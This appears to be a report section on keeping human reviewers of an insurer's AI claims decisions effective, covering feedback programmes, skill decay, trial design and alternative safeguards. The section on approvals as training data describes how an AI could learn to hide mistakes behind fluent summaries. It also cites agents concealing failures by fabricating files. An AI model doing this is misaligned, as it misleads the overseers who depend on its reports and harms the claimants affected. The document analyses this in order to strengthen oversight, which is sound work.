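A feedback loop that improves the AI can still make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors a day at launch, 6 obvious and 4 subtle, and the reviewer catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. Developers learn mostly from what the reviewer catches, so they repair the obvious errors first.

The AI now makes 4 errors a day instead of 10, and the dashboard figure falls from 4% to 1%. But the reviewer still misses 2 errors a day, because the repair removed only errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway. The repair does save correction time and protect claimants from a less careful reviewer. The hit rate has dropped from 0.80 to 0.50, although the reviewer is just as good at finding each kind of error.

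The low-prevalence effect could then make things worse, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the reviewer began to catch only a quarter of the subtle errors, 3 a day would get through, more than before the repair. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be in claims review, so the one-quarter figure is only an illustration.

Fixing known errors in the AI is still worthwhile. But to reduce the errors that reach claimants, developers also need to know about the errors that reviewers missed, which they can find through audits and appeals.

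Wu hopes that automated checks for known failures will free people to look for new ones. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but people looking for new failures rarely find any.

### When approvals become training data

In most of the loop described so far, developers learn from errors that reviewers caught, but they can also treat each approved output as an example of good work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could make reviewers worse at their job. An alert reviewer might question an AI agent's plan, while a tired one might accept it because the explanation is fluent. If developers count every approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve, and reviewers may then check even less carefully.

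Suppose an AI makes 20 wrong refusals, ten with a plain explanation that exposes the mistake and ten with a smooth summary that hides it. The reviewer catches eight of the first ten but only three of the second ten. The approved examples then contain two wrong refusals with plain explanations and seven with smooth summaries, so training on them would teach the AI to hide its mistakes better, even if nobody wanted careless reviewers.

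Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and do not test it. Some of its links have much better support than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who oversee AI come to check less well | Experiments support this in some settings, but few cover more than one session with current AI |
| Developers use people's reactions to train and judge AI systems | This is common practice |
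| People readily accept fluent or agreeable output | Chatbot studies support this, but applying it to tired reviewers of agents is an inference |
| Training on those approvals makes output easier to approve without making it better | Conjecture, by analogy with chatbots that learn to flatter their users |
| The new output weakens checking further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures people are unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files. That research shows that agents can hide failures, but not that they learned to do so from careless approvals.

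Developers increasingly train AI on feedback from other AI models, which Mitchell and colleagues see as one more reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the system. AI feedback could also weaken the loop they describe, because tired reviewers' approvals would matter less. But if the model giving the feedback was trained on such approvals, it might have learned to prefer the same smooth summaries.

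To find out whether the loop exists, Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. A correlation would not prove that training caused the change in style, since longer sessions might affect both the agent and the reviewer. Comparing two copies of the same AI, one trained on all approvals and the other only on audited ones, would provide stronger evidence.

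They also argue that developers should use approvals for training only if they audit them against independent measures of oversight quality. The insurer could go further and train only on decisions that an auditor has confirmed, but it would then have far fewer examples. At launch, ten reviewers handle 10,000 decisions a week and reject 5.9% of them (some wrongly), so they approve about 9,400. Auditing 40 decisions per reviewer would cover only 400. The insurer would know much more about those 400, however, because a reviewer can approve a claim without reading it.

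## Designing and testing a feedback programme

A feedback programme can lengthen reviews, raise the override rate and please the reviewers without helping them catch more errors. An insurer should therefore decide what outcome it wants to protect before choosing any feedback. A usable target specifies a class of errors, a minimum hit rate and a limit on false alarms. For example, reviewers might have to catch at least 80% of the AI's wrong decisions on claims for treatment abroad while rejecting no more than 2% of its correct ones.

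Reviewers also need a target for working without help. Suppose the insurer adds an automated checker, a second AI that flags doubtful decisions by the first. The main target applies to ordinary days, when reviewers can see the flags. But the checker may break down or miss a new kind of error, leaving reviewers with only the policy and the claimant's documents. The insurer might accept a hit rate of 60% in those cases.

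Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. The target for unaided work covers taking over, and the main hit rate covers detecting errors. Working together also requires the false-alarm limit, because a reviewer who rejects the AI's good decisions loses some of its benefit.

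### Which measures to rely on

The best measure is how many of the AI's real errors reviewers catch, together with their false-alarm rate, both determined by an independent audit. The next best is how many planted errors they catch, which is a weaker test because it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Behaviour ranks third. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on thinking with AI, proposes measuring the time and effort people put into cross-checking and the quality of the evidence they seek. Quality of evidence is the better measure, since a reviewer can spend six minutes on the wrong document. The rate of agreement with the AI is a weaker measure still. The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the Durham police tool, that figure alone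 doesn't show whether officers were deferring to the system.

Self-reported trust belongs at the bottom. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies of whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They argue that trust ratings don't show this, because someone can trust an accurate AI highly without ever assessing its advice. (Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so even the better measures have had little testing on professionals.)

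High trust can even be a bad sign. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people who reported more trust in an AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, but no more likely to when it was right. Asking people what they noticed can also mislead. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer their choices. A warning at the right moment reduced how often they went along with the manipulation from 71.7% to 53.7%, but they were no more likely to flag it or report having noticed it, so a survey of awareness would have missed the benefit.

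### A better checker can leave weaker reviewers

The insurer needs the second target because good automated help can weaken the people behind it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how this could happen even in a well-run organisation. In their model, an organisation decides in each period how much practice and training to pay for. Skill fades by 15% per period unless the organisation renews it. Evidence from people and from the automated checker adds up:

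$$d'^2 = \text{baseline} + \text{skill} + \text{checker}$$

The baseline is what people untrained in the task could detect. The table compares three organisations at a false-alarm rate of 5%, after a long period in which their checkers worked.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill, in units of d′² | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
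|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters. Nobody has observed a real team fall from 99.3% to 21.5%, and the model's periods don't correspond to weeks or months.

This happens because practice adds less to detection when the checker is better. In the organisation with the best checker, one more unit of skill would raise detection by only about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works. With the weakest checker and equally unskilled people, it would add about 10 points. The organisation with the best checker therefore stops paying for practice, even though the same unit would add about 16 points on the day the checker fails.

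The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, so giving up practice gives better results on average. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors missed during a failure can do. Requiring the organisation to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during a failure would add about 15% to its costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

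The result depends on human skill and automated checking being substitutes. A tool that helps experts more than novices could make skill more valuable. In the model, skill and checking are substitutes at every level of evidence only if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, slightly more than the claims reviewer's 2%. Below that rate, a better checker still reduces the investment in skill if untrained people using it would catch at least half the errors. The model leaves out automation bias, so a real team could do worse than it predicts.

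A plan to retrain people once the checker fails may come too late. Suppose reviewers' d′² falls by 10% a month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. Reviewers must then start with 1.372 times the d′² they need in the fourth month, because it will have fallen three times by then. To still catch 60% of errors in that month, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would have to start by catching about 74%.

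### Testing reviewers with and without help

Gan and Gan also propose a way of measuring these quantities in real teams, which would be useful even if their model turned out to be wrong. At the insurer, it would work like this:

1. Auditors collect claims that the reviewers haven't seen and establish the right answers independently. If they have too few real errors, they plant known ones in verified cases.
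2. Reviewers judge some of the claims with the automated checker and others without it. The insurer calculates d′ for both.
3. The insurer scores the checker alone on the same claims.
4. It repeats the test with new claims after several months, having recorded how much unaided work and training each reviewer did in between.

At the organisation with the intermediate checker, for example, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, which gives d′ values of 2.99 and 1.645. Their squares are 8.96 and 2.71, and the difference of 6.25 is what the checker adds. If the checker's own squared d′ were well above 6.25, that would suggest that its evidence overlaps with the reviewers' or that they are using it badly, for instance by deferring to it. If the checker only gives flags, some of the gap would arise because a flag carries less information than a graded score. If the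 checker's own score falls from one test to the next, it may have failed without anyone noticing.

The test needs many cases. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for that organisation and about 0.32 for the claims reviewer, who catches 80% of errors and rejects only 2% of correct decisions. A fall in the reviewer's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.60 lowers d′ by 0.59. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.45, so one reviewer's results could not reliably show even this large a decline, but the average over ten reviewers could. Correct cases are plentiful, and increasing their number to 400 reduces the reviewer's standard error to about 0.20.

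At the usual pace, one person needs a full working day to judge 200 claims, and two days to test both with and without the checker. If a team of five shares the work and each person judges 20 wrong and 20 correct decisions without the checker, the team will judge 100 of each in a little over an hour and a half.

This test measures what reviewers can do when they know somebody is watching and half the cases are wrong. The insurer also needs to audit their ordinary work, because a reviewer who does well in the test but misses errors at work has a different problem from one who does badly in both.

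### How much practice is enough

Some US industries already set minimums for recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours in the job under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an operating test each year. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

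Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. An organisation also has to record the practice. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

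Gan and Gan argue that the minimum should depend on the detection target, not on a number of hours, so the insurer can't simply copy seven shifts a quarter. It could start by having each reviewer assess 20 foreign claims a month without the checker, then increase the number if unaided d′ falls. It could also copy the supervised return for people who have been away from the work.

### A trial in the claims office

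Most of the evidence on feedback comes from short experiments or from settings other than AI review, so an insurer that introduces it should test whether it works. A randomised trial could divide teams of reviewers into four groups:

| Group | What reviewers see |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Only their ordinary work |
| AI error dashboard | The AI's audited error rate, by type of claim |
| Personal feedback | Whether they caught each planted error, and which document would have exposed it |
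| Personal feedback and closed-loop correction | The same, plus what the developers changed because of reviewers' corrections |

The insurer should randomise teams rather than individuals, because people who sit together will talk about planted errors. It should also plant the same number of errors in every group and tell only the last two groups about the results. Otherwise those groups would see more errors as well as more feedback, and the insurer couldn't tell which had helped. The drawback is that planted errors make the first group's work slightly different from ordinary work.

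If developers repaired the AI only for the fourth group, its reviewers would face fewer and perhaps harder errors than the other groups. Every group should therefore use the same repaired AI, but only the fourth should hear what its corrections changed. Comparing the third and fourth groups would then show whether hearing about repairs keeps people checking.

The trial could take ten months. In the first month, nobody gets feedback, and the insurer measures each team's hit rate, false-alarm rate and unaided skill. Feedback runs for the next six months. For the last three, the insurer withdraws it from a randomly chosen half of the teams in each of the three feedback groups. It repeats the measurements in the seventh and tenth months. If the teams that lost their feedback do as well as those that kept it, the insurer may be able to run feedback intermittently instead of paying for it all year.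 But three months without feedback can't show whether the benefit lasts for a year.

The main outcome should be how well reviewers catch the AI's real errors, since six months of practice on planted errors will probably make them better at finding planted ones. The auditors should judge each claim blind, as in any audit, and also shouldn't know which group it came from. The insurer should name one main comparison in advance, such as personal feedback against no feedback, because a trial with many comparisons will probably produce a "significant" result by chance.

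If the automated checker isn't yet in use, Gan and Gan suggest introducing it to teams in random order, a stepped-wedge design. Teams with the checker and teams still without it can then take unaided tests at the same time. Comparing their results would show whether the checker erodes skill, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not establish.

### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose the hit rate falls to 65% without feedback but stays at 80% with it. The standard formula for the number of errors needed in each group is

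$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar h(1-\bar h)} + 0.84\sqrt{h_1(1-h_1)+h_2(1-h_2)}\right)^2}{(h_1-h_2)^2}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two hit rates and $\bar h$ is their average. It gives about 138 errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an error rate of 2%, auditors would have to double-check about 6,900 decisions per group to find that many.

That calculation treats every error as independent, but errors reviewed by the same team are not. A team with a rushed manager may miss more of all kinds. If each group has $k$ teams, the audit finds $m$ errors per team, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in catching errors comes from differences between teams, the results are worth only

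$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for reviewers of AI decisions. If it is 0.05, six teams per group can never be worth more than 120 independent errors, however many claims the auditors check. Twelve teams would be enough, with 26 errors from each.

| Difference to detect | Errors needed per group | Decisions to double-check per group, all claims (2% wrong) | Decisions to double-check per group, foreign claims only (11% wrong) |
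|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 65%, ignoring teams | 138 | 6,900 | 1,255 |
| 80% against 65%, 12 teams per group, $\rho$ = 0.05 | 312 | 15,600 | 2,840 |
| 80% against 74%, ignoring teams | 772 | 38,600 | 7,020 |

The last row matters because audit and feedback in health care produced an average gain of 6 percentage points. If feedback helps reviewers about as much, a trial of the size described here would probably miss the gain, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that feedback doesn't work. With $\rho$ at 0.05, detecting a gain that small would take at least 39 teams per group.

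At €10 per audit, restricting the trial to foreign claims would cut the cost of one round of measurement in all four groups, in the second row, from €624,000 for a random sample of all claims to about €114,000. The insurer would learn nothing about other claims, but its target concerns foreign claims.

Twelve teams of five in each group makes 240 reviewers, so this is a trial for a very large insurer or several working together. A department of ten can still test its reviewers' skill and audit their work before and after it introduces feedback, but it can't be sure that the feedback caused any change.

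### Other remedies worth testing

Feedback takes time that reviewers could spend in other ways. One alternative is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. In the 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people recruited online to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

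| When the AI was wrong | Followed its wrong suggestion | Identified the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three "think first" designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The designs helped, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. Across all the questions, people did about equally well whether or not the design made them think first.

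Later results are mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion on written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Those who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial mostly shows how doctors use good advice. It did not separate out the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for oversight. The researchers also saw signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent opinion. An insurer should therefore have the reviewer and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.

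Asking people for extra effort doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog*, a warning worked on its own, but a version that also required a written response had no detectable effect compared with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. In two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, incomplete explanations meant to make people think reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but did less well than full ones. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found such designs can make automation bias worse.

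Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output may also fail to stop them deferring to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

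For the insurer, the strongest argument for having reviewers decide first may be that it gives them practice and also measures how the AI affects their decisions. Suppose reviewers decide five of their 20 foreign claims a day before seeing the AI's answer, and each of the five takes an extra four minutes. That adds 20 minutes a day and produces about 100 independent decisions a month. Where the auditors know the right answer, the insurer can see whether a reviewer was right alone and then switched to the AI's mistake. The EDPS also suggests this check as a way to detect automation bias. Half the teams in every group of the trial could decide first, which would test the practice without adding teams.

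Breaks and rotation are cheaper, but breaks did not improve detection in the Oslo airport test, and rotation has less evidence behind it. The EDPS discusses limited terms or rotation for overseers as a way to keep them impartial, not alert, and reports no trial of either. Before adding breaks, the insurer can check whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a session. If they don't, there is no late-session decline for more breaks to fix. Rotating reviewers into a month of assessing claims by hand is more promising because it restores practice, but it also needs testing.

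Another option is to review fewer decisions and choose them better, for instance by checking only foreign claims. This costs less, and it should weaken the low-prevalence effect because a larger share of the decisions reviewers see are wrong. A fair comparison with the other remedies must also count the errors in claims that nobody reviews. When those are included, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in foreign claims has a hit rate of only 44% across all claims. People whose claims are not reviewed also get no protection from the AI's mistakes. The EDPS raises this concern about sampling and recommends representative samples, with more scrutiny where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low.

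### What to do about a bad result

The insurer should set its rules for action before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain bad ones away. A department of ten could find 100 AI errors each quarter by auditing about 910 foreign claims, at a cost of about €9,100. If the insurer acts whenever reviewers have caught 72 or fewer of those errors, it will detect a fall in the hit rate to 65% about 94% of the time. It will act unnecessarily in about 3% of quarters when the true rate is still 80%.

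What it does next should depend on the skill test as well as the audit.

| Audit of ordinary work | Test without the checker | Likely problem | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many missed errors | As good as before | Reviewers check too little or have become reluctant to reject | Reduce other work and quotas, and check whether $f$ has fallen too |
| On target | Worse | The checker is covering for lost skill | Schedule regular work without it |
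| Too many missed errors | Worse | Reviewers can no longer recognise the errors | Retrain them, and add a second reviewer until they pass a new test |
| Errors caught, but too many correct decisions rejected | As good as before | Reviewers have become too ready to reject | Show them correct decisions that they rejected |

If the AI's own error rate rises sharply, the insurer should return to the previous version or pause the AI, whatever the reviewers' scores. It should also look for causes in the system before blaming individuals. The EDPS argues that when somebody misses a critical alert, the organisation should ask why it allowed so many alerts and why its procedures were inadequate.

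The trial needs its own decision rules. The insurer might adopt personal feedback if it raises the hit rate and the money saved by missing fewer errors exceeds the cost of extra false alarms, planted errors and staff time. If the results are compatible with both no benefit and a gain of 10 points, the trial is inconclusive, and the insurer should extend it or choose the cheapest option. If every group falls below the minimum, none of the feedback tested was good enough, and the insurer shouldn't keep a method just because its group did best.

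### When to use another safeguard

Another safeguard should replace human checking when reviewers can't meet the target even in a test with plenty of time and every document. Better feedback can't help much if the documents don't reveal the error. Human checking should also be replaced when a decision takes effect before anybody can examine it, or when nobody can establish the right answer and so the insurer can't find out whether the checking works. The target may also be too high. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps less than a sixth of the skill needed to catch 99% of errors without the checker at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

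Gan and Gan suggest several alternatives for the period when a checker has failed: a second source of evidence, a delay, suspending the service, or accepting more false alarms. Accepting more false alarms is the easiest to arrange. In their simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts the worst-prepared organisation's detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the claims reviewer's hit rate has fallen to 0.60, rejecting 5% of correct decisions instead of 2% would raise it to about 0.75. After the update, the change would save about €58 a day in missed errors and cost about €59 in wrongful rejections, so it is hardly worth doing. If the AI went back to 10 errors a day, the change would save €146 a day and cost €57.

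A second reviewer can help too. The EDPS describes having the second person either check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing that decision. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors and missed errors independently, together they would catch 84%, but their false-alarm rate would nearly double, from 2% to about 4%. In practice they will often miss the same subtle errors, particularly if both read the same AI summary or one knows what the other decided.

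Software is the better safeguard against some errors. If the AI keeps mistaking nightly hospital invoices for duplicates, a fixed rule that compares the dates will catch the mistake whenever the dates are legible, without relying on a reviewer's attention. For large payments, the insurer could wait a day and require an independent assessment. If an AI agent can delete records, the insurer can remove that permission or make every deletion reversible. When none of these is possible and reviewers still miss the target, the insurer should stop using the AI for those decisions. The EDPS warns that human oversight doesn't justify deploying a defective system.
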